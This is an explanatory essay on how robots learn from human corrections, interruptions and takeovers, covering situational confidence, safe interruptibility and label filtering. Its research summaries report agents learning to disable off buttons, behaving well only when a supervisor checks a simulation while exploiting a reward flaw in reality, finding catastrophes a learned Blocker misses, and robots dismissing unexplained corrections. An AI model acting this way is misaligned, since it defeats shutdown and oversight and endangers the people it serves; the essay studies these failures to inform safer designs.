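Yamagata and colleagues suggest showing the reliability scores to the system's manager. If a trainer's score is low, the manager could instruct or replace the trainer, or check whether the reward function is wrong. The manager can't tell from the score which of these is needed, and would have to look at the actions where the trainer's feedback conflicted with the reward function.

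## What should a robot do with a correction it cannot explain?

A trainer's low reliability score may mean that she makes mistakes or that the reward function leaves something out. A single correction can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a robot's owner pushes its arm away from her body to keep coffee off her clothes, but its designers never gave it a feature for distance from people. No weighting of the features it has can explain her push. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates β for the current input and treats it as situational confidence, a measure of how well the robot can explain what the person did.

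### Estimating the objective and β together

Let θ be the weights that a person puts on the features of a trajectory ξ, and let R_θ(ξ) be the resulting reward. Under the Boltzmann model, she chooses ξ with probability P(ξ | θ, β) proportional to exp( β·R_θ(ξ) ).

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot keep a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of θ and β, and update it after each input:

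b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so only weight vectors of length 1 are considered. This makes values of β comparable with each other, though a single value has no meaning on its own.

A small example shows how the update works. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want a low path or one that avoids the laptop, and that β is equally likely to be 0 or 3. She can choose a low path, a path clear of the laptop, or a path far from her body. Either of the first two is worth 1 if it matches what she wants and 0 otherwise. The third is always worth 0 because the robot has no feature that would make it attractive. The table shows what the robot believes after one choice.

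| Path she chooses | Probability that she wants a low path | Probability that β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 77% | 59% |
| Clear of the laptop | 23% | 59% |
| Far from her body | 50% | 12% |

If she chooses the third path again, the robot becomes 98 per cent sure that β is 0, which would mean that she acts at random. Her choice is sensible both times, but repeating it makes the robot more certain that she has no reason for it.

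The robot also learns nothing about θ from her choice. When β = 0, every exponent is zero, so each of N trajectories has a probability of 1/N whatever θ is. The update then multiplies the probability of every θ by the same number, and rescaling cancels it:

b′(θ) = (1/N)·b(θ) / ( sum of (1/N)·b(θ′) over all θ′ ) = b(θ)

A robot that is certain that β = 0 therefore has the same beliefs about its owner's wishes after she intervenes as it had before.

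### A perfect demonstration that looks unreliable

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table. It knows three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. They gave it three demonstrations:

- A computer-generated path that kept the cup as close to the table as possible. The robot found the right weights, with the highest available β.
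- A person's attempt at the same thing. The robot again found the right weights, but with a lower β and less certainty, because the person's movement was imperfect.
- A computer-generated path that kept the cup as far as possible from the person's body. The robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights and favoured the lowest values of β.

The third demonstration contained no errors but received a lower β than the clumsy human one. If the robot read β in the usual way, as a measure of how rational the human is, it would conclude that its best teacher was the least rational. The low value came from the robot's own list of features.

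### Asking, dismissing and weighting

The paper considers several ways a robot could use this estimate. When working on a task with a person, the robot could stop and ask for clarification if the most likely β falls below a threshold for every θ. When the robot is carrying out a task near a person who occasionally corrects it, the paper suggests that it may be appropriate for the robot to dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on. The robot could also keep planning with its updated beliefs, so that poorly explained inputs have little influence on the plan.

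Suppose the arm is carrying hot coffee to the table when a baby crawls under its path, and the owner pushes the arm aside. The robot has no feature for people, so β is low for every θ.

If the robot dismisses the push, the arm yields while she pushes, then returns to its planned path and carries the coffee over the baby. To prevent this, she has to keep holding the arm or find the stop button.

Planning with the updated beliefs has the same result. The beliefs haven't changed, so neither has the best path. The paper also describes a version that multiplies the value of a path under each θ by β, which gives priority to the parts of the task the robot is most confident about. But if β is equally low for every θ, it is a common factor:

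expected value of β·R_θ(ξ) = β × expected value of R_θ(ξ)

The common factor makes every path look less valuable without changing their order, so the robot still picks the one over the baby.

Only stopping to ask changes what the arm does, and it protects the baby only if the arm stops where the owner pushed it. A robot that returned to its path before asking would put the coffee back where it endangers the baby. The owner may also be too busy picking up the baby to answer. Until she does, the robot could stay off the old path without drawing any conclusion about her preferences. A low β is a good reason not to change θ, but it doesn't mean the original plan was safe.

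If the owner had bumped the arm with her elbow, β could be just as low. Dismissing the push would then be right, and asking would waste a few seconds. The estimate doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the robot has to choose its response based on how much harm each mistake would do. The paper's suggestion for robots working close to people therefore seems backwards, because those robots are the most likely to need stopping for a reason nobody programmed.

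Robots that move among pedestrians use the same estimate more cautiously. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) presents a method that updates β together with the place a pedestrian seems to be heading for. As β approaches zero, the method treats all possible movements as nearly equally likely, so a planner that avoids the places where the person might be has to keep clear of a larger area. The robot therefore becomes more careful around people whose movements it cannot explain, whereas a robot arm that dismisses corrections continues as if nobody had touched it.

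### Experiments with a seven-joint arm

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues first tested the method on demonstrations by 12 people. Each person guided a seven-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot knew the same three features as before.

| What participants tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, for 10 of 12 people |
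| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear weights, and a very low β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with a high β for some people, a very low β for others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

In the last case, the best path according to the robot's formula immediately lowers the cup close to the table and then moves it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot interpreted as a poor attempt. A low β can therefore also occur when the robot has the relevant feature but defines it differently from the person.

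Corrections are harder to handle because the robot has to respond within moments, and comparing every θ with every β takes too long. The researchers instead estimate β from the effort in the push. Let u be the push, as a list of torques on the joints, and u* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Then:

β = k / ( 2λ·( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) )

Here k is the number of joints, λ sets how much people mind effort, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques. The denominator measures wasted effort. As a simplified example, suppose the only feature the robot knows is height, and the owner pushes the arm down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 0.3. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 1 straight down, so the waste is 1.09 − 1 = 0.09. If the sideways force is 3 instead, the waste is 10 − 1 = 9, and β is a hundred times lower. The robot counts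 the sideways push as waste even if the owner had a good reason for it, because it has no feature that represents that reason.

Another 12 people each pushed the arm to change the cup's angle or its distance from the table or from themselves. The robot didn't learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers calculated β for the recorded pushes several times, each time assuming the robot had a different set of features, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another. On average, β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes also noticeably changed the features the robot did have, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

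These recordings gave the researchers a way to turn β into a probability w that a push is explained. The learning rule scales each change in the weights by approximately this probability:

new θ = old θ − α·w·( features after the push − features before )

The minus sign appears because θ here measures how much the person dislikes each feature. The step size is α. If w is 1, the update is the ordinary rule for learning from corrections. If w is 0, the weights stay the same.

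In the final study, 12 new participants corrected the robot as it learned. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each participant worked with both a robot that used a fixed β and one that estimated β, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed participants the desired path in advance so that everyone taught the same thing. The table compares the robot that estimated β with the one that used a fixed β.

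| Measure | Robot had the feature | Feature was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between actual and desired features of the path | No significant difference (p = 0.999) | Smaller (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Smaller (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.35) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). This makes sense because, as the researchers acknowledge, a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright by ignoring pushes meant to correct it. The study shows that ignoring corrections the robot can't explain protects what it has already learned. It doesn't show whether ignoring them is safe, because it had no task in which carrying on after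 such a correction would hurt someone.

### When a missing feature goes unnoticed

In the third row of the table of demonstrations, some participants moved the cup away from their body and, in doing so, also moved it around the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. If the owner later puts the laptop away, a robot that has learned this may carry coffee straight over her lap.

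A person may want something outside the robot's hypotheses, while one of those hypotheses still fits her input fairly well. The robot then treats the remaining mismatch as slight noise in her movements. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. A richer set of features doesn't necessarily help, because the more hypotheses the robot has, the more likely one of them is to fit any single input by accident.

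Their remedy is more varied data. Any single input may fit some hypothesis, but as varied inputs accumulate, eventually no hypothesis fits them all. In the experiment, the demonstrations that ignored the laptop lowered the robot's confidence once it considered all 12 together. But a correction that prevents a rare accident may come only once, and the robot has to decide how to respond before it gets more data.

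The paper also acknowledges that the method can't tell whether the error is in its list of features or in its model of human choice. For instance, a person who consistently misjudges distances could produce the same low β as one who cares about a feature missing from the list.

### Learning the missing feature

A robot that suspects it lacks a feature can try to learn it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks its owner for "feature traces" when β falls below a threshold. To give one, she places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, for example directly over the laptop, and guides it to where the feature is absent. She repeats this several times from different directions.

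The method assumes that the feature decreases along each trace, apart from some noise. Each pair of points on a trace therefore gives a comparison, and a neural network can learn the feature from these comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. A trace of 39 points, the average in the paper's data, gives 741 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then learns from the original push as it would from a correction it could already explain.

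Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared learning from traces with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature each, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data they tried. In a simulated version, 12 people with technical backgrounds gave ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. However, the researchers had told them which feature to teach. An owner who has just grabbed the robot's arm may not be able to identify what was wrong, and the paper notes that something as abstract as comfort would be hard to demonstrate.

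The traces also take time. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) allowed ten traces for each missing feature when it compared this approach with a method that needs no preset features. Each trace also starts at its worst point, so to teach the robot about babies, the owner would have to begin by holding its arm over a baby or at least a doll.

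Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, avoid the danger by collecting traces from a virtual robot. They also let the person correct the scene instead of the arm. The robot repeats the same motion while she moves objects until she finds the motion acceptable, so only the objects she moved can explain the change. In one test, an irrelevant cup stood next to the laptop that mattered. No model could learn from arm movements alone that the laptop was the reason. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned a feature close to the true one. This addresses the confusion between correlated features directly, but the researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested the idea with users.

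A robot can also learn why someone intervened by letting them explain. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which a language model checks whether the robot's current features cover a spoken or written correction. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. For example, when a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to all electronic devices, and removes features it classifies as irrelevant.

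In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path. A method that could only add features scored 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden a feature it already had. In a user study, 12 people typed corrections and rated FLEX significantly higher than two alternatives at understanding their intent. However, FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which according to the paper breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If an owner has an unusual reason for a correction, the robot could therefore still be unable to explain it, because the language model can't infer the reason.

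In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a person takes control of the robot, shows a better movement and describes the problem, for example that the mug should stay upright. A model that handles both images and text proposes a rule for when the correction applies and what to avoid when it does. The system checks the proposed rule against all the recorded corrections of the same type. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots using this system made 61.0 per cent of the possible progress on their tasks, compared with 35.1 per cent with the next-best method.

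Their system assumes that every takeover had a good reason. It sets the threshold for applying a rule low enough that the rule would have triggered before each recorded takeover. This suits the baby example because one intervention is enough to create a rule. But a single mistaken takeover could lower the threshold and make the robot change its behaviour when nothing is wrong.

A robot can also ask about features it has but may have misunderstood. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β. If the β for distance from the laptop is near zero, the demonstrations can't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names the doubtful one, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. The robot in *Asking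 Smarter Questions* (2026) also looks for features the teaching has left unclear, but it asks the person to choose between trajectories.

Merker and colleagues tested three kinds of request for new demonstrations with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations raised its normalised reward by 0.021 on average. When it asked without any explanation, the reward fell by 0.018, and when it first showed what it had learned so far, the reward fell by 0.016. The changes are small, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, which it could do only because the feature was already on its list. A robot with no feature for distance from people would have to use one of the vaguer requests, neither of which raised the reward in this study.

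## Should an agent learn anything from being interrupted?

When an owner hits the stop button, the robot observes only that she stopped it and when, whereas pushing its arm aside would also show it a different movement. Jeon and colleagues think the robot should still infer that it was about to do something wrong. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) argue instead that an agent should obey an interruption but learn its task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

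### How interruptions distort learning

In their main example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing. A trip outdoors so earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers set the higher reward for carrying because they wanted the boxes brought in.

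Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if operators mostly stop trips that are going badly, the remaining trips make going outdoors look better than it is.

An agent may also learn to prevent the interruptions. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated agent that earns reward by standing in a blue cell, and a button that moves it away. When someone uses the button during training, the agent eventually learns to walk to the button, disable it and return to the cell. Even with the detour, it earns 9,945, close to the maximum. The paper's remedy is to hide the interruption from the learning algorithm. Pressing the modified button moves the real robot but gives the algorithm a simulated state in which the robot is still in the blue cell, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the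 button.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong don't hide anything from the agent. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as an event in its environment. Their scheme has three parts: a function I that says whether to interrupt the agent in the current situation, a policy π_INT that it follows while interrupted (such as standing still), and a number θ between 0 and 1 that limits how often an interruption takes effect. If π is the policy the agent has learned, its actual behaviour is:

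INT(π) = θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

The agent follows π_INT with probability θ·I and π the rest of the time. Off-switch games study whether an agent should let a person stop it, but that question doesn't arise here because the agent doesn't decide whether to comply.

To test whether interruptions have distorted π, take the situation the agent has reached at time t, after all the interruptions so far. Let V*(t) be the total reward that the best possible policy could expect from there if nobody interrupted again, and V_π(t) what π could expect. The policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is a sequence of values of θ rising to 1 for which:

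V*(t) − V_π(t) → 0

(A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero.) The warehouse robot that stays indoors fails this test. Its policy earns as much as possible while the operator keeps stopping it, but it would earn less than the best policy if the operator left it alone, and that gap never shrinks to zero.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r just received and the discounted value of the next state s′. They differ only in how they value that state:

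Q-learning target: r + γ·( highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ )

Sarsa target: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

The warehouse example shows why this matters. Suppose that each job starts indoors, where the robot can sort (reward 0.6, end of job) or go out (reward 0). Once outside, it can carry in a box (reward 1) or return empty-handed (reward 0), and either ends the job. An interruption forces it to return empty-handed. With γ = 0.9 and no random exploration, the algorithms settle on these values:

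| Share of trips the operator stops | Value of sorting | Value of going out, Q-learning | Value of going out, Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Q-learning estimates the value of being outside from the best action available there, which is carrying a box, whether or not the operator lets the robot do it. Sarsa averages over what actually happens next, including the times the robot is forced back inside. Its value for going out is 0.9 × (1 − p), where p is the share of trips the operator stops, so the robot stays indoors once p exceeds one third.

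Orseau and Armstrong's "Safe Sarsa" fixes Sarsa with a small change. It draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the operator forced, and the value of going out returns to 0.9.

If the operator stopped every trip, even Q-learning would fail, because the robot would never carry a box and learn the reward for doing so. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so θ has to stay below 1 while approaching it. In one schedule that works, the agent explores at random with probability c/√n and θ is 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With m actions, the agent then has at least a c·c′/(m·n) chance of trying any particular action on its nth visit. These chances add up to infinity because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

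This is awkward because θ is the probability that the robot stops once someone has pressed the button. With c′ = 1, the robot ignores one press in ten on its hundredth visit to a state and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes it ignore fewer presses but learn more slowly.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The Q-learning robot stops when an interruption takes effect, but on the next job it sets off outdoors again, no matter how many times the operator has brought it back. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky describes one subproblem of corrigibility as ensuring that the agent doesn't learn to avoid future interruptions. This doesn't require the agent to learn what was wrong.

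Orseau and Armstrong can accept this because they assume the designers have already written a correct reward function. But in their own example, the operator presumably brings the robot in because rain could damage it or the boxes. If so, carrying a box through the rain isn't worth 1, and the interruptions were the robot's only sign of this. A safely interruptible robot still treats trips in the rain as its best option, so it will make one on a rainy day when nobody is watching.

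The guarantee also covers only the long run, so it doesn't limit how much interruptions can distort the agent's behaviour in the meantime. For Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, the proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents. The paper extends the result to an ideal agent in any computable deterministic environment, but no computer could run that agent. The paper leaves open how to handle scheduled interruptions. If the robot is shut down every night at 2am, for example, it ought to learn enough to put down its box at 1:59.

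The paper also leaves open whether policy search, which tries whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, can satisfy the definition. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested one such method, an evolution strategy. Their agent could either do its task or exploit a flaw in the reward, both in a simulation and in reality. In reality, exploiting the flaw earned a reward of 3 and doing the task earned 2. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checked what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the job, with a penalty of 3.

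Q-learning kept trying to exploit the faulty reward in reality, and the supervisor caught it every time. Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1. The evolution strategy earned the most by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here even though it earned less, because it ignores interruptions and its repeated failures make it obvious to the supervisor that the reward needs fixing.

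### Learning from blocked actions

Some actions are too dangerous to let an agent keep attempting them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) treats each interruption as a label marking the action as catastrophic. A person watches the agent, replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one before it takes effect, and gives the agent a penalty. The system records every state and action and whether the person blocked the action. A neural network called the Blocker then trains on these records and permanently takes over the blocking. Zhang and colleagues accordingly classify a block as strong negative feedback, which is the interpretation that safe interruptibility rules out.

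The researchers tried this on three Atari games, with about four and a half hours of human oversight for each. They counted one outcome per game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for moving the paddle near the bottom.

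A penalty without blocking didn't work nearly as well. Agents trained this way learned enough to cause far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped entirely, so they still needed the Blocker to keep them safe. In Pong, the catastrophes continued because the agents forgot what they had learned. Long after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of attempting a catastrophic action in a given situation still swung between one in a billion and 0.3.

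The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where the agent scored more points than on the second, so the agent could score more by finding deaths that the Blocker would miss. After 16 million frames it found one. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The tampering detector of Uesato and colleagues failed in much the same way once an agent trained against it.

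The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels. After retraining, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. A few wrong interruption labels had a large effect, and people found them by inspection rather than giving doubtful labels less weight. The researchers also set the Blocker's threshold to block some safe actions rather than let a catastrophe through.

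Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human time the method needs:

time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempted catastrophe per 166 observations, collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Interruptions become rarer as an agent's behavior improves, which leaves fewer to learn from. Once an agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

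### Learning from takeovers

In recent robotics work, the person who interrupts a robot usually also takes the controls and gets it out of trouble, which shows the robot what it could have done instead. Training on these takeovers can help a lot. In *Recova* (2026), it raised a robot's average success from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. *AutoIntervene* (2026) focused takeovers on moments when the robot was failing. This raised average success over seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points, with about 74 per cent less recorded control time than collecting full demonstrations.

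It is less clear whether a takeover means the robot's last action was bad. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots. By the researchers' estimates, the robot's action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Instead, people took over after the robot had made no progress for a while. The people's own actions were also worse than those of a well-trained policy, and *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality. An algorithm that penalizes the last action before a takeover, or copies everything the person does next, will therefore often learn the wrong thing.

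The timing of a takeover also affects its value for training. In one simulated task in *TimelyDAgger* (2026), opening a drawer, a robot succeeded 42 per cent of the time after training on immediate takeovers and 78 per cent after training on takeovers at step 80, with the same amount of expert data. Presumably the later takeovers covered more of the situations where the robot needed help.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use takeovers as hints about what to try, adding a bonus to the value of whatever the person does during a takeover. In an ordinary learning algorithm, that bonus would also raise the value of the actions that led to the takeover. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the action that got the robot stuck would gain up to 0.45, and the robot could learn to get stuck on purpose. Orseau and Armstrong worried about agents that seek interruptions as well as agents that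 avoid them.

The method prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. The robot chooses actions using the estimate that includes the bonus. The other estimate uses only the task's reward and supplies the value of the next state, so the bonus applies only to the takeover itself. When the researchers merged the two estimates, success fell as they raised the bonus. With separate estimates, a two-armed robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best alternative they tested never succeeded.

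An agent can also be trained to avoid takeovers. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a robot hand to predict when its operator will take over and to steer away from those situations. On a drawer-opening task, the share of time under the operator's control at the end of training fell from 11.3 to 1.8 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that fewer takeovers aren't an improvement if failures increase. In this case the robot also did better with the takeover pedal switched off, opening the drawer in 19 of 20 attempts instead of 15.

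Orseau and Armstrong designed their definition to rule out this kind of avoidance. The avoidance was harmless here because the operator followed a strict rule of taking over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace, had lost its grip on the object, or was about to lose it, so avoiding takeovers meant avoiding failures. Yin and colleagues still keep the predictions out of the reward because they reflect the operator's habits and attention as well as real risk. They warn that a more or less cautious operator might require recalibration. They tested only one operator, with one training run per task and method.

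### The reason for the interruption

Whether an agent should learn from an interruption depends on why the person interrupted it. If the operator stops the warehouse robot because vehicles are crossing the yard, she objects to what it is doing, and the robot should learn to stay out of the yard. If she stops it to replace a worn wheel, it should learn nothing about the yard. The robot may be unable to distinguish the two cases.

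Langlois and Everitt ran two tests that show what happens when an algorithm treats all changes to an agent's chosen actions alike. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random and it has trouble reaching its goal. The agent should ignore the changes to its actions in the first test and take them into account in the second.

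| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the agent's own next action | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm gets exactly one of the two cases right. The designer can do better by deciding in advance which changes count as interruptions and which belong to the environment. For the whisky, the designer would record the action the agent chose rather than the one it performed, so that the algorithm learns that choices made while drunk tend to go wrong.

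One of the two possible mistakes can be much worse than the other. Suppose that sorting indoors is worth 0.6, and that a trip across the yard is worth 1 if the operator was only doing maintenance but −20 on average if she was objecting to the traffic. When nobody is there to stop the robot, it should stay indoors if the probability p that she was objecting satisfies (1 − p) − 20p < 0.6, which holds for p above about 2 per cent. While she is there to stop it, ignoring her reason for interrupting does little more harm than a wasted trip.

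The simplest way to tell the robot why it was interrupted is to record the reason. *Physical AI* recommends this for takeovers, because pulling a robot back from danger and showing it how to finish a task teach it different things. The strict rule used by Yin and colleagues allows only one kind of reason, so the reason doesn't need to be recorded. A stop button could have a separate setting for maintenance, though an operator rushing to press it in an emergency may not choose the right one. A robot could also try to infer the reason from past interruptions, but if nearly all of them were for maintenance, it would probably attribute the first real objection to maintenance too.

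## How can correct interventions come to be treated as noise?

An agent that estimates which labels are wrong can dismiss a correct intervention, even if it doesn't model people's reasons. Several mechanisms can cause this. Researchers have demonstrated some of them, mostly in other fields such as medical imaging and lending. The rest are inferences from how the learning methods work.

### Rare vetoes among ordinary labels

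Suppose a household robot has 1,000 labels. Of these, 980 concern ordinary choices, such as which of two routes is better, and 30 of the 980 are wrong. The other 20 are correct vetoes that contradict what the robot has learned, such as "don't carry that over the baby". Its designers briefly train a reward model on all the labels and then drop the 50 that fit worst, which is the high-loss filtering described earlier. The model might fit the labels like this:

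| Labels | Number | Probability the model gives each label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct | 950 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, wrong | 30 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Vetoes, correct | 20 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The 50 labels with the highest loss are the 30 errors and the 20 vetoes. The filter therefore removes 3 per cent of the ordinary labels and every veto.

The designers would probably count this as a success. All 950 remaining labels are correct, so accuracy on ordinary test comparisons should improve. Overall accuracy can improve too, even if the test data contain the same proportion of vetoes. For example, on 1,000 new comparisons, 20 of them vetoes, the unfiltered model might get 950 of the 980 ordinary ones and 15 of the vetoes right, while the filtered model gets 975 and none. Accuracy would rise from 96.5 to 97.5 per cent, even though the robot would now make the wrong choice every time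 somebody would have vetoed it.

These numbers are made up, but real image classifiers show the same pattern. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for learning from unreliable labels. One of them, Co-teaching, trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss images for the other to learn from. When the researchers mislabelled about a fifth of a set of skin-lesion images, Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the most common lesion type. It discarded every correctly labelled image of two of the rarer types early in training, and its accuracy on those two types was zero. Their correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels.

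Ma and colleagues also built a set of tissue images in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the least common. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, Co-teaching raised overall accuracy at the end of training from 82.5 to 87.6 per cent, but it did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes. A method that limits how much a network memorises without discarding any labels reached 87.1 per cent and beat ordinary training in every class.

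They found something similar with real labelling errors. On eye scans that community health workers had graded for diabetic disease, Co-teaching matched ordinary training for the first three grades but failed completely for the last two. If the paper lists the grades in order of severity, those two are the worst stages of the disease.

*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) warned that networks ignore some correct examples with large losses, so selection methods handle imbalanced data badly. Developers filter human preferences in related ways. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) suggests that labels are most likely to do harm when they disagree surprisingly with a validation set. A correct veto can meet this criterion if the validation set contains very few vetoes.

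None of this work tested vetoes, so extending the result to them is an inference. The inference is most plausible when the vetoed situation looks much like many ordinary ones. If the situation is obviously different, a network may learn the veto quickly, and the loss would then be low. (A robot without a feature for babies would have the further problem of low situational confidence in the veto.) Repeating the filter on new data could make the problem worse, because a model trained without vetoes will probably fit the next ones even less well.

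### Harm that never happens

Vetoes are also hard to check, because a successful veto prevents the accident that would have shown it was right. If the owner stops the robot before it spills the coffee, the robot observes a trip without a spill.

In a related problem, which statisticians call "selective labels", people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody sees whether the defendant would have come to court, and the data can't show this without further assumptions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem after cardiac arrest, when treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. For the uncertain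 cases, it relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that learning only from the visible outcomes can go as wrong as the model allows. In lending terms, its example is a bank whose applicants would all repay. A feature x is −1 for nine-tenths of the applicants and 1 for the rest. The bank estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θx), where θ lies between 0 and some maximum, and lends whenever θx is at least 0.

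If the bank could see whether every applicant would repay, the best θ would be 0, and it would lend to everyone. But a bank that starts with any positive θ lends only to applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the bank gives the other nine-tenths of applicants less than a 1 per cent chance of repaying. More retraining can't correct this, because the bank never lends to them.

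When a supervisor vetoes a robot's action, this also leaves a gap in the robot's data, because the robot never observes what the action would have done. The easiest way to fill the gap is with the robot's own prediction. The method of Yamagata and colleagues does something close to this when it judges a trainer's labels partly against the policy the agent has already learned.

A robot that scored corrections against its own preferred solution would count valid alternatives as mistakes. In the human takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded, the robot's latest action usually looked fine, and a separately trained value estimate rated the final policy's actions at least as highly as the people's. The researchers think this was mainly because people were solving the task differently, for example by grasping an object from the other side.

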